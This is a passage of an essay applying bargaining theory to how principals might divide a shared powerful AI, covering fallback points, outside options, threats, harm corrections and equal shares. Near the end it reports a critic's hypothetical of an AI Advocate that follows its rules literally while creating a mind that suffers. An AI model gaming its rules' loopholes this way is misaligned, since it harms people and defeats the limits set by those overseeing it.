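|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 55.1 | 57.7 | 43.5 | 42.3 |
| Proportional | 50.9 | 51.6 | 47.5 | 48.4 |

Waiting is wasteful under both rules because B dislikes the gamble. Both countries would be better off with a guaranteed split of 56 to 44 than waiting for the Nash result. But if they settle now, the Nash solution gives A slightly more than the entire gain from avoiding the gamble, so B does better by waiting for the facts. Under the proportional rule, both countries prefer to settle now.

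Thomson and Chun's condition, together with some standard requirements, leads to proportional rules, also called weighted egalitarian solutions. Bossert and Peters (2022), in *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem*, derive the same family from a weaker form of the condition. However, somebody has to choose the ratio of the parties' gains, and the rules violate Nash's condition that rescaling a party's utility should not change the outcome. Two states that already distrust each other's forecasts would also have to agree on how to compare their welfare.

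One can also keep Nash's formula by requiring less of it. *Nash's bargaining solution when the disagreement point is random* (2005) deals with parties who, if their first talks fail, learn the true fallback and get a second chance to agree. One of its conditions excludes only cases where a party would be certain to do better by waiting. The nervous B isn't certain of that, since it would get only 29 units if the epidemic came. A second condition requires that some fixed fallback can replace the uncertain one. Only the Nash solution measured from the average fallback meets both of these and the standard conditions. Without the second condition, several other solutions are possible, so using the average needs a defence.

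Bossert and Peters (1999) consider pessimists, who judge a rule by the smallest gain it might give them. A rule that always reaches the Pareto frontier is efficient for pessimists only if a forecast that gives one party a smaller gain also gives the other a smaller gain. The half-surplus rule meets this condition. Each country gains 40 if B's fallback is 8 and 34 if it is 20, so both judge the rule by the second forecast. It is strange to call B a pessimist here, though, since B ends up with 54 units under that forecast and only 48 under the first. Its gain is smaller only because its fallback is higher.

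All of this assumes that the countries agree on the odds, which they may not. Suppose A is sure that the fallbacks are 16 for itself and 10 for B, while B is sure that they are 10 for A and 16 for itself. Each then expects 53 of the 100 units from a deal made after the facts are known, so no split can meet both expectations. Some of the relevant facts are also private. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) models two parties who know exactly what each agreement would be worth to both of them, but not how much the other dislikes disagreement. Governments are often in that position. B's health ministry may know how badly prepared the country is for an epidemic, and it has good reason to hide this from A.

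Waiting has a further problem that the theory doesn't cover. The principals can observe the world without the AI only while nobody builds it, so once the system is running, nobody will ever know whether B would have reached 14. A two-year delay might reveal two years of growth, but the principals would go without the AI for that time, and the rest of the forecast would be as disputed as before. In practice, they would have to settle under uncertainty or ask an arbitrator to pick a number.

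### Making the world without AI a real alternative

The forecast so far assumes that nobody builds a powerful AI if the talks fail. That is plausible when the project needs something from every principal, such as chips that only one of them makes and electricity that only another can spare. If a principal can build alone, refusing the deal leads to a solo AI, and A, with its strong industry, might then turn down 49 units.

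The alternative is to enforce it. davidad's list calls for effectively worldwide limits on the computing power anyone may use, and for monitoring to support them, because otherwise someone else may deploy an unsafe system first. The fallback should include the losses from enforcement, which would probably be greater for A because it has more data centres to inspect and close. If A loses 4 units and B loses nothing, the fallbacks are 8 and 14, and A gets 47.

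In September 2026, the American legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an attempt to write the no-AI path into law. According to their summary of the same name, nobody could develop or deploy an AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency would monitor advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until the agency had set up rules and a review process.

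The superintelligence ban would forbid the shared AI along with its rivals, leaving the principals nothing to bargain over. To serve as a fallback, it would need an exception for a system that all the principals had approved. The pause comes closer, since it holds development back only until there are rules that would let it resume. The ban might also remove existing tools. Reason's article on the bill, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), takes the bill's definition to cover systems already in use. If that is right, people would lose tools that a forecast of life without the shared AI assumes they would have, and the country that relies on those tools most would lose the most.

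A law in one country also binds only that country. If A passed such a ban and B did not, A would give up its solo AI while B could still build one. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Export controls may slow a country that buys its chips abroad, but they have little effect on one that can make its own.

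Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. By early December 2026 it had not become law. According to Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026) that Sanders was still calling for both a pause and a ban. Negotiators meeting that month could not truthfully have told each other that nobody would build the AI if they failed to agree.

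## The best AI each principal could build alone

If nobody can promise that the AI will stay unbuilt, each principal will consider its solo AI, the best system it could obtain without the others if the talks failed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that country A, with its strong industry, would get 60 units from a solo AI. Country B would get only 5, less than the 6 it has today, because A's system would take much of the business of B's firms. The surplus is 100 − 60 − 5 = 35, and an equal split gives A 77.5 units in total and B 22.5.

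With present holdings as the fallback, the split was 52–48. The shared AI could do the same work in both cases, yet B loses more than half its share because of a system that A may never build.

### When a shared AI is worth joining

Critch argues that the parties won't build a shared AI unless each of them prefers joint ownership to having its own machine, and that if they don't build it, whose values it should serve is moot. Difficult bargaining can also prevent a shared AI, since parties who can't agree on terms are more likely to give up and build separately. Even a very fair way of setting the fallback could therefore do harm if it takes too long.

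Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee that both countries will accept the shared AI. Pareto optimal policies maximise weighted sums of utilities, but no pair of weights picks out the range of splits that both countries would accept, from 60–40 to 95–5. If A and B get equal weights, every split of the 100 units has the same sum, so 10–90 ranks level with 77.5–22.5, even though A would refuse 10–90. If A gets slightly more weight than B, the sum is highest when A gets all 100 units, which B would refuse because it can get 5 alone.

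Critch calls the missing condition BATNA dominance, after the negotiators' abbreviation for "best alternative to negotiated agreement". As one remedy, Critch suggests adjusting the utilities slightly so that the frontier curves and each point on it has its own weights. If x units count as x − x²/1000, for example, a weight of 0.53 for A selects a 77.5–22.5 split. The split is very sensitive to the weight, though. A weight of 0.5 divides the units evenly, and anything from about 0.56 upwards gives A everything.

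Participants in much smaller shared systems can also be better off alone. In federated learning, phones or hospitals train one model together without pooling their data. For a hospital with unusual patients, the shared model may be less accurate than one trained only on the hospital's own records. That hospital then has a reason to leave, even if the shared model is the best one on average.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think it would often not matter if a party like the hospital left. Where an AI has little effect on outsiders, they see "no great loss" in each party running its own system, because the parties miss only the gain from cooperating. Failure to agree is more dangerous where the systems do substantial harm to others, because it can lead to mutually destructive conflict or to some operators profiting at the expense of the rest.

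Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer many AI systems with different uses, each following norms negotiated by the people affected, to a single AI that maximises everybody's combined preferences. They argue that no developer with a realistic chance of building the single AI has the incentive to do so, and that it would concentrate too much power. On this view, a fallback made of separate AIs is close to the goal if good norms govern them, and is alarming only if those norms are missing.

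For A and B, the missed gain is 35 units, more than a third of what the shared AI could achieve. That seems a large loss even if neither country harms the other. If the solo AIs were worth 60 and 35, the loss would be smaller, and the main reason for a shared system would be to prevent harm.

### Claims about systems nobody has built

A can't show B its solo AI, because that AI doesn't exist. Critch notes that a party may exaggerate its alternative so that the other will "sweeten the deal". If A says it could get 80 units alone and B believes it, the procedure gives A 87.5 units and B 12.5.

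B can exaggerate too. If B claims 25 while A claims 80, the claimed fallbacks add up to 105 and the procedure finds no acceptable split. The countries then build separately and get their true fallbacks of 60 and 5, losing 35 units in total because they exaggerated.

The most convincing way for A to prove its claim is to start building, but this is expensive and looks to B exactly like the start of a race. A procedure that rewards large solo projects will also encourage principals to start them, even those that would rather share.

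Honest disagreement may be easier to handle than bluffing. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27.

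The same trick could help two countries that disagree about a chip factory. Suppose A is building one that will be finished whether or not there is a deal. A's solo AI would be worth 60 if the factory works and 20 if it fails. A puts the chance of success at 90 per cent and B puts it at 10 per cent. They could sign a deal that gives A 77.5 units of the shared system if the factory works and 57.5 if it fails, with B getting the rest. A expects 75.5 units from this and B expects 40.5, which add up to 116 even though the system can provide only 100. Both are glad to sign because of these expectations, though one of them will get less than it expected.

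Such a deal needs something the parties can still observe after they sign, such as a factory. They will never see how good the solo AI would have been, so much of their disagreement can't be turned into a bet. Critch's model also assumes that each party knows what the other really believes, which is a strong assumption for two governments with reasons to bluff.

### Walking out and waiting

So far, the AI that A could build alone has set A's fallback. Much of bargaining theory instead treats it as an outside option, meaning something A can get only by leaving the talks for good. This is separate from what the parties have while the talks continue, which for A and B is their current 10 and 6 units.

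*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects Nash's formula to a game in which the parties take turns making offers. In one version they want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down. Each version has a single equilibrium of credible strategies. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the equilibrium outcome approaches the Nash solution, provided one measures gains from the right disagreement point.

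A and B take turns making offers. If B rejects an offer, it has to wait before making its own, so A needs to offer only as much as B would get by waiting. If waiting reduces each side's gain by 10 per cent, the country that makes the first offer gets about 53 per cent of the surplus. This advantage shrinks as the delay between offers gets shorter, and the division approaches an equal split. Adding half the surplus to each country's starting point, 10 for A and 6 for B, gives A 52 units and B 48.

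Now let A leave and build alone for 60. It won't accept 52, so B has to offer more, but B needs to offer only 60. Suppose B offers 61 and A threatens to walk out unless it gets 77.5. The threat is empty because walking out would cost A a unit. A therefore gets 60 and B gets 40. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, state the general rule: an outside option is irrelevant unless it is worth more than its holder would get by bargaining, in which case the holder gets exactly the value of the option and the other side gets the rest. (If both sides could do better outside, there is no agreement.)

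The table shows how A's result depends on its solo AI under each reading, with B's solo AI always worth 5.

| Value of A's solo AI | A gets if the solo AIs are the fallback | A gets if they are outside options |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.5 | 52 |
| 40 | 67.5 | 52 |
| 60 | 77.5 | 60 |
| 80 | 87.5 | 80 |

On the second reading, A gains nothing from improving its solo AI until that AI is worth more than 52 units to A. Beyond that point, A gains a full unit for every unit of improvement, whereas on the first reading it gains half a unit per unit throughout. B's solo AI does not affect the outcome, because B would do far better with any of these deals.

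Which reading fits depends on how the talks can fail. Binmore and Eguia, in a chapter of *State, Institutions and Democracy* (2017), edited by Schofield and Caballero, argue that outside options are the right fallback if each side makes one final demand and incompatible demands end the talks, because both sides then get their outside options. But people who say they have made their last offer can usually make another. When offers can continue, Binmore and Eguia measure gains from what each side gets during a deadlock, and use outside options only to rule out deals that someone would walk away from. They think this approach obviously suits wage talks better, and wonder why economists still use outside options as the fallback. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, found that this approach also predicted laboratory bargaining well.

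AI talks may not last long enough for this. An election, a leak or a breakthrough by a third country could end them while both governments still want a deal. In the model of Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, as such an interruption becomes more likely, the fallback moves from the deadlock towards the outcome that would follow the interruption. Suppose both countries discount the future at 5 per cent a year, and an interruption would leave each with its solo AI. If the yearly chance of interruption is also 5 per cent, the fallbacks are halfway between deadlock and the solo AIs, at 35 and 5.5, and A gets about 65 units. If the chance is 20 per cent, A gets about 72. If it is 1 per cent, bargaining alone would give A 56, which is less than its outside option of 60, so it gets 60.

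The more patient party also gets more. If there is no risk of interruption, and A discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and B at 10 per cent, A gets two thirds of the surplus over deadlock, for a total of 66 units. The split is even more uneven if each side loses a fixed amount from delay instead of a percentage. In one such model, a party that loses less from delay and makes the first offer takes the whole surplus, however small the difference between the two losses.

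The turn-taking model assumes that A can't build alone without leaving the talks. If A can run its own project while its diplomats keep negotiating, the solo AI adds to A's payoff during the deadlock. Once the AI is finished, that payoff is 60, and the earlier result of 77.5 applies again. The outside-option reading therefore suits cases where A has to choose between the two projects because the solo one uses up something the shared AI would need, such as the only large supply of chips. If A is a government with money to spare, this reading probably favors B too much.

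Barth (1991), in *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining*, modelled a strike in which the workers' income falls as the strike goes on. Their outside option then affects the wage even when it is not good enough to make them leave. Similarly, if A's current systems were becoming outdated during the talks, the AI it could build alone might affect the deal even before that AI was good enough to make A leave.

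The parties can also affect each other's payoffs during a deadlock. When a labour contract expires, workers may be able to strike or to carry on under the old terms, and the two kinds of deadlock cause very different losses. Busch and Wen, in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, point out that early bargaining models ignored any relationship between the parties apart from the bargain itself. A might stop selling computing services to B during the talks, which could cut A's deadlock payoff from 10 to 9 and B's from 6 to 2. An equal split of the surplus would then give A 53.5 units. A can already get 60 through its outside option, so the embargo would gain it nothing, but an embargo might be worth trying if A's solo AI were weaker.

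All these results are fragile because they depend on when a party can leave. In the standard model, a party can leave only after rejecting an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a variant, suited to quick deals made over the telephone, in which a party can leave as soon as the other rejects its offer. That game has several equilibria, and in some of them a threat to leave is credible. Nobody knows which model a negotiation over a powerful AI would resemble.

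### What the other principals would do

A's 60 units also depend on how B reacts when the talks fail, and on whether anyone else joins in. Here are four invented possibilities, with the solo results used as the fallback in each:

| If the talks fail | A's fallback | B's fallback | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both build at their own pace | 60 | 5 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| Only A builds | 64 | 3 | 80.5 | 19.5 |
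| Both race | 35 | 2 | 66.5 | 33.5 |
| B builds with country C | 45 | 20 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

The race is worse for both countries than building calmly, because they cut corners on safety and spend heavily to stay ahead. It still raises B's share of the deal by 11 units, because A would lose 25 units in a race and B only 3.

If each country would race whatever the other did, the values of 60 and 5 for the calm case are not a realistic prediction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention this kind of situation, the prisoner's dilemma, where each side follows its own interest and both end up worse off. A designer who wants a prediction should use the AI that A would actually build, which may be much worse than the best one it could build in peace.

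A solo AI may also need suppliers, and a rival buyer can reduce the AI's value to its builder even if the rival ends up buying nothing. In a separate example, A could get 80 units from its own project but must buy the chips from C, the only maker. If neither had an alternative, A and C would split the value 40–40. B also wants the chips but could get only 30 units from them, so it can't bid enough to affect the price. If B could get 50 units from them, C could demand 50 from A, leaving A with 30. The arithmetic follows Binmore and Eguia's treatment of two buyers and one seller.

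With three or more principals, some of them can combine against the rest. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a study of how agents too far apart to communicate might still cooperate, gives an example of three parties who get 5, 5 and 15 when each pursues its own goals. The third does so well because it benefits from what the others do for their own reasons. All three could do better with a compromise that gives them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two have no reason to accept 6, because they could pursue a goal they share and get 8 each, leaving the third with 5.

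In this example, no agreement can give the third party its 15 and also stop the other two from breaking away. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using separate action as the fallback. He suggests instead using what each party could secure if the others formed whatever alliances suited them but made no threats. This lowers the third party's fallback from 15 to 5 and leaves the others at 5.

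This seems right as a prediction, but it is hard on the third party, which has done nothing except benefit from its neighbours' habits. It also makes the fallback much harder to calculate. With ten principals, the designer would have to guess what each of over a thousand possible alliances would build.

### Threats

The fallbacks so far are equilibria, in which each principal does the best it can for itself if talks fail, given what the others are doing. But a party may gain by committing itself to an action that would hurt the others more. Nash (1953), as described by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, modelled this as a two-stage game. The parties first make binding threats about what they will do if they fail to agree. They then bargain, with the threatened outcome, called the threat point, as the fallback.

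Treutlein shows how much difference threats can make with a two-player example in which each player gets 3 in equilibrium. If that equilibrium is the fallback, the Nash solution gives them 4 each. But the second player has another action, which would reduce its own payoff from 3 to 2 and the first player's from 3 to −3. If it commits to taking this action if they fail to agree, the Nash solution gives the second player 4.75 and the first 2.5, so the first player accepts less than the 3 it would get in equilibrium with no deal.

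The split depends only on the gap between the two fallbacks, so either country gains by threatening something that would hurt the other more than itself. If only B makes a threat, of a reckless race, the split moves from 77.5–22.5 to 66.5–33.5. A could threaten sabotage that would lower its own fallback by 2 units and B's by 20. If only A makes its threat, the split is 86.5–13.5. If both countries make their threats and the damage adds up, the fallbacks are 33 for A and −18 for B, and the split is 75.5–24.5.

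The threats move the deal by only two units, but they make failure much worse. Without a deal, the two countries would now have 15 units between them instead of 65. If negotiations sometimes collapse by accident, a procedure that takes threats into account is dangerous even when the threats nearly cancel out.

Threats also work only if the other side believes them. Once the talks have failed, B would rather build calmly than race recklessly, so to be believed it must commit to racing in advance. Treutlein doubts that people can often do this. He also argues that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and should not measure their gains from a point chosen to frighten them. These arguments favour the equilibrium over the threat point, but his own three-party example counts against the equilibrium, and he suggests looking at newer threat-resistant designs.

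An AI project could make commitments easier. A country could program its systems to start a race automatically if the talks failed, and show the code to its rival. The principals would be unwise to adopt a procedure that rewards anyone for building such a system.

### Removing gains that come from harm

Even if a designer excludes threats, the fallback can still include harm that A would do in the ordinary course of building its AI. Gauthier's proviso, which earlier removed A's gains from a blockade, also applies here. Gauthier decides whether A has made B worse off by comparing B's position with what it would have been in A's absence.

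Suppose that 8 of A's 60 units would come from harming B, and that B loses one unit for each unit A gains this way. Correcting for this reduces A's fallback to 52 and raises B's to 13. The surplus is still 35, and the split becomes 69.5–30.5 instead of 77.5–22.5. As with seized holdings, each unit that the proviso returns to B moves one full unit of the final deal from A to B.

The principals will mainly argue about what counts as harm. Perhaps 3 of the 8 units come from diverting a shared river to cool A's data centres, and 5 from winning customers away from B's software firms. Diverting the river is easy to classify as harm. Taking the customers is harder to classify, because B would have kept them in A's absence, but most people think a firm may take business from a rival by selling something better. If only the river counts as harm, the fallbacks are 57 and 8, and A gets 74.5 units to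 B's 25.5.

Harm may also destroy more than it transfers. If A gains 8 units by harming B and B loses 15, the corrected fallbacks are 52 and 20, and the split is 66–34. The countries then have a reason to deal with the harm even if they never build anything together, because stopping it would save 7 units overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that parties who can't agree on a shared AI will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. But if the countries bargain from the uncorrected fallbacks of 60 and 5, they split the saving equally and end up with 63.5 and 8.5. Stopping the harm would by itself leave them with 52 and 20, so B has to give A 11.5 units in return for stopping.

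This smaller agreement would reduce the loss from a later failure to agree, but it would not improve B's position in talks about the shared AI. The gap between the fallbacks is still 55 units, so a bargain that started from 63.5 and 8.5 would again give A 77.5 and B 22.5. If B wants the proviso applied, it should insist on that before signing anything.

A may correctly object that the proviso replaces a realistic fallback with an imaginary one, since A could get 60 units alone. But A still has a reason to stay, because the corrected split gives it 69.5 units, 9.5 more than it would get by leaving. When harm moves units one for one, A keeps a reason to stay until the proviso has removed 17.5 units from its fallback. Beyond that, the designer would have to choose between applying the proviso in full and keeping A in the project.

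## Equal shares of resources

With solo AIs as the fallback, A's head start in building AI carries over into the deal. An arbitrator who wanted to ignore that head start could give each country half of the computing power meant for the shared AI. If the talks failed, each would use its half for its own goals.

Suppose A would make 45 units from its half and B only 30, because A's engineers get more out of the same machines. Together the halves make 75 units instead of 100, since each country repeats work the other has done. Splitting the surplus of 25 equally gives A 57.5 units and B 42.5, almost twice what B got when the solo AIs were the fallback.

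But A could still get 60 units by building alone, so it would refuse 57.5. Equal shares work as a fallback only if A can't take its machines and leave, perhaps because the principals have already pooled them or because nobody owns the resources yet. Otherwise B would have to accept 40 so that A gets 60.

### Moral theories with their own money

Philosophers have developed this kind of fallback furthest for Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's problem of bargaining between the moral theories that one person finds plausible. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines an agent for each theory and divides the person's money and time among the agents in proportion to the person's confidence in each theory. The agents can spend their shares separately or make deals. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, develops a similar account in more detail. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant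 (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, compare the theories to traders in a market.

In the simplest case, Jane is giving away her fortune. Under one theory, she should fund deworming pills for distant children, and under another, she should support local soup kitchens. If she is 60 per cent confident in the first theory, its agent spends 60 per cent of the money on deworming and the other theory's agent spends the rest on soup kitchens. Neither agent has anything to offer the other, so they make no deal and the fallback is the final outcome.

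Trade matters in a second case. Jane now has equal confidence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that it is wrong to create anyone. She can fund a fertility project, a contraception project or bed nets against malaria. Write f, c and m for the fractions of her money that go to each. Kaczmarek and colleagues score the outcome as

10f − 10c + 3m for the utilitarian, and

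−10f + 10c + 3m for the anti-natalist.

Each agent starts with half of Jane's money. Whatever the anti-natalist does, the utilitarian scores more by spending on fertility than on nets, and the anti-natalist likewise scores more by spending on contraception. So fertility and contraception each get half the money (f = c = 0.5), the two projects cancel out, and both agents score zero. If both agents buy nets instead, each scores 3. Since the fallback is zero for both, the Nash product is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is highest when all the money goes to nets (m = 1). Neither agent ranks nets first, but both prefer them to the result of acting separately.

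If Jane is 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism, the fallback scores are 2 and −2, and the Nash solution puts about 88 per cent of the money into nets and 12 per cent into fertility. Plant suggests that very unequal shares can rule out a compromise, because an agent with £1,000 might prefer putting up with a little opposition from an agent with £1 to giving up its favourite cause. That is right if the agents can only agree to spend everything on the compromise. With the scores above, though, they can still make a small deal in which the poorer agent puts its £1 into nets and the richer one moves about £1.20 there, which is roughly as much of the richer agent's spending as the poorer one could have undone.

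Deals can also cover later decisions. In one of Lloyd's examples, two agents with equal shares have 100 units of money to spend now and will get another 100 later. One cares mostly about the first decision and the other mostly about the second. Both score 750 if each spends half the money both times, but 1,100 if each lets the other make the decision it cares less about. Two countries could similarly take turns directing a shared AI.

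Principals would need firmer contracts than Lloyd's agents have, however. If the person loses confidence in a theory between the two decisions, Lloyd thinks the theory's agent should lose some of what the other agent promised it. That makes sense for one person, who shouldn't be ruled by beliefs they have given up. But a country that let its rival go first on those terms might later get less than it was promised.

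### Where the shares come from

The philosophers support proportional shares mainly because many people find the result in Jane's first case obviously right, and some large donors already split their giving in a similar way. The leading rival approach averages the theories' scores, weighted by confidence. Suppose each theory implies that its preferred charity does five times as much good as the other's, and Jane is 60 per cent confident in the first theory. Every dollar moved to deworming then raises the average, so on this approach she should give her whole fortune to deworming.

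Proportional shares also limit the influence of extreme claims. Plant imagines a charity that supposedly saves souls from eternal damnation. Someone who averages scores and has almost no faith in the religion may still have to give the charity everything, because the stakes are so high. With proportional shares, the religion's agent gets a tiny share of the money however much it thinks is at stake. This would be useful with real principals, who have reason to exaggerate how much they care.

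Kaczmarek and colleagues also argue that their fallback follows from the comparison with a market, where people own things before they start to trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead judge a fallback by its results.

The main objection is that this assumes the most important step, that 60 per cent confidence should bring 60 per cent of the money. A market needs some initial distribution of property, but nothing about markets shows that it should be proportional to confidence. Confidence could instead set the weights in the Nash formula, as it does for Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, and the money would then often be divided differently. One can reply that proportional shares are the natural starting point. Lloyd calls them each theory's "fair share", which seems honest, but it means that fairness is an assumption of the model, not a result.

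This gap is wider for countries. A person's degrees of confidence add up to 100 per cent and belong to that person, but an arbitrator has no comparable basis for deciding what part of an AI belongs to A. Choosing equal shares is a moral judgement, and A will probably want an argument for it.

The method also requires resources that are still useful when divided. In another of the joint paper's cases, someone has enough bricks to protect one of two flooding mineshafts, with 10 giraffes in one and 20 canaries in the other. Using half the bricks on each would kill all the animals. For this case, Kaczmarek and colleagues replace shares with a different fallback that gives each theory a chance of making the whole decision. If half of the computing power couldn't run any AI worth having, both countries would have a fallback of zero and the split would be 50–50.

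### Leaving with an equal share

The theory of fair division studies how to divide goods among people with equal claims to them. Its equal-split guarantee requires that everyone like what they get at least as much as an equal part of every resource. Neither bargaining formula leaves anyone worse off than the fallback, so a deal with equal shares as the fallback meets this guarantee. In the example, A is guaranteed at least 45 units and B at least 30. B isn't guaranteed half of the AI's work, and gets 42.5.

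Trading from equal shares helps most when the parties want different things. In a separate example, countries A and B share 10 units of computing power and 10 of land. A scores each unit of computing power at 7 and each unit of land at 3, while B scores them at 4 and 6. With five units of each, both countries score 50. If they swap A's land for B's computing power, A scores 70 and B scores 60. Neither would then prefer the other's share, because A would score only 30 with all the land and B only 40 with all the computing power. Economists have long liked this procedure because, with equal budgets and the same prices, each person could have bought what anyone else bought, so nobody has grounds for envy.

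In *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982), the economist John Roemer counts a group as exploited if its withdrawal from the economy would leave its members better off and everyone else worse off. Whether it would depends on what the members take with them. A serf with a plot of land and tools would do better by leaving with those and no longer working for the lord. A factory worker who left with only the ability to work would starve, but might do better with a per-head share of all the property in society.

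The earlier deal gave A 77.5 units and B 22.5. If B left with only its own assets, it would get the 5 units of its solo AI, so by that standard it has no complaint. If it left with half of the computing power, which is its equal share if we assume for now that the countries have equal populations, it would get 30 units and A would fall to 45, so by that test the deal exploits B.

Roemer also considers the case where people who withdraw take a per-head share of everyone's skills. If A makes 45 units and B makes 30 only because A has better engineers, sharing the engineers' skills equally as well would make the two halves equally productive, and the final split would be 50–50.

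### Equal in what?

An arbitrator who wants to give A and B equal shares must first decide what to measure. Equal computing power gave a split of 57.5–42.5. If the arbitrator divided money instead, B could rent time on A's well-run machines, which might raise B's fallback from 30 to 36. The split would then be 54.5–45.5. If the arbitrator divided only land and each country kept its own machines, the fallbacks might be 52 and 10, and A would get 71 units.

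Equal resources also favour principals with goals that need fewer resources. Perhaps B makes only 30 units because it wants to irrigate a desert, which takes more computing power than anything A wants. The arbitrator could compensate by giving B 60 per cent of the machines. If output rises in proportion to computing power, each country would then make 36 units and the final split would be even. But the same correction would reward B if it made 30 units because it had neglected to train its engineers, and an outsider may not be able to tell the two cases apart.

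Writers who expect AI to open up space have proposed dividing its resources too. *Splitting the Sun Equally* proposes giving each person about a ten-billionth of the Sun's energy. Nobody could use that much at home, so people would assign their shares to projects such as terraforming planets or building continent-sized habitats. A share would be more like a vote on what to build, since the energy has little practical use until some of the projects exist.

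In an August 2026 comment on *In Defense of ASI Socialism*, a reader called Denkenberger very roughly estimated that an equal share of everything within reach would give each person a part of a swarm of solar collectors as large as the Earth, a star in the Milky Way and a whole galaxy. The star would typically take thousands of years to reach, so two people with a star each may have very unequal shares if one star is much further away. If two principals, A and B, each got half of space but only A could build the ships, B's half would be worth whatever A chose to pay for it.

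### Equal among whom?

So far A and B have each received half because there are two countries. If A has 300 million people and B has 30 million, equal shares per head would give A about 91 per cent of the computing power and B about 9. In the table, output again rises in proportion to computing power, so A would produce 90 units with the whole stock, and B would produce 60.

| How the arbitrator divides the computing power | A's fallback | B's fallback | A gets | B gets |
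|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half to each country | 45 | 30 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Per head, with 300 million people in A and 30 million in B | 82 | 5 | 88 | 12 |
| Per head, with the populations the other way round | 8 | 55 | 27 | 73 |

This choice changes the deal far more than the choice between money and computing power did. It also changes the result of Roemer's test. A has ten times B's population, so if it left with a per-head share it would get 82 units, more than the 77.5 it got in the deal based on solo AIs. B would fall from 22.5 to 5. By that test, A, the country with the strong AI industry, is now exploited in the deal based on solo AIs.

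The case for dividing the AI by population is that a country's goals matter because people live there. If each country gets half, a citizen of B has ten times as large a share as a citizen of A. The case for giving each country an equal share is that a small country would otherwise have almost no say, and that A's government would direct all of A's 91 per cent, including the shares of any citizens who despise it. Dividing by headcount is even stranger when the principals are firms, because a firm with 200 employees may have millions of customers.

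Giving each principal an equal share also gives principals a reason to split. If A split into two countries with the same goals, they would together hold two thirds of the computing power. With the surplus shared equally among three principals, the two successors would get 73 units between them and B would get 27. Moral theories can't gain by splitting when their shares are proportional to their probabilities, because the versions of a theory divide its original share between them. Splitting can matter, though, to a person who always follows the likeliest theory. Plant points out that such a person may change course on noticing that consequentialism, at 60 per cent, is really two theories at 30 per cent each, while a rival has 40.

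A country that splits doesn't gain a larger share per head, since its population stays the same, but future people may be able to copy themselves. Commenters on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* called this an obvious way to break any scheme that gives out shares of space per person, and the essay's author suggested counting all the copies as one. That should work for a while, though two copies who have lived apart for fifty years may agree on very little. Equal shares also depend on who counts. Yampolskiy (2019) mentions proposals to include future people, people who might never exist, and animals, each of which would make everyone else's share smaller.

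### A utopia for each person

Some people would divide the whole future into private shares so that nobody had to agree on a single set of goals. Yampolskiy proposed a separate simulated universe for each person. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give everyone a personal utopia, designed by an AI called an Advocate that works out what its owner would want on reflection. People could pool their resources to live together. Roko leaves the size of each person's share to negotiation, but a commenter suggested that an AI with good goals could impose equal shares of computing power.

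The value of such a division as a fallback depends on the rules that protect it. If A could use its half of the computing power to flood B with propaganda, B's half might be worth 10 units to B instead of 30, and the split would shift in A's favor, from 57.5–42.5 to 67.5–32.5. Roko's rules would forbid using a utopia as a weapon, along with "unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it".

Thomas Cederborg, a critic in the same discussion, argues that no list of rules would be enough. Suppose Bob wishes nobody harm but believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's Advocate may not torture anyone, and it may create only minds that consent to being created. It follows both rules by creating a version of what Steve might have become, whose personality leads it to welcome its creation and then suffer without anyone doing anything to it. Steve is horrified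 because he regards this being as himself in some sense. People could close that loophole, but Cederborg expects a cleverer AI to find others that no human would think of.

Roko replied that the AIs enforcing the rules could be as capable as the Advocates, and that the system could keep Bob's Advocate from ever learning that Steve exists. He also proposed a veto that would let anyone stop a computation in someone else's utopia by giving up as many resources as the computation uses. The system would destroy both sets of resources.

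If everyone starts with equal shares, the veto lets some people destroy what others own by giving up resources of their own. Ten people with modest needs could give up nine tenths of what they own and destroy everything that nine others have. A majority of 55 per cent could destroy everything the other 45 per cent own and still have a tenth of all resources left, which might be plenty for them. Roko answered that a majority with such wishes would prevent anyone from building ELYSIUM, and that the system should forbid threats. But Cederborg's cases don't depend on threats, since some people might simply prefer to spend their spare resources this way. Roko admitted that he had no fully satisfactory answer to the problem of people wanting rights over each other's utopias.

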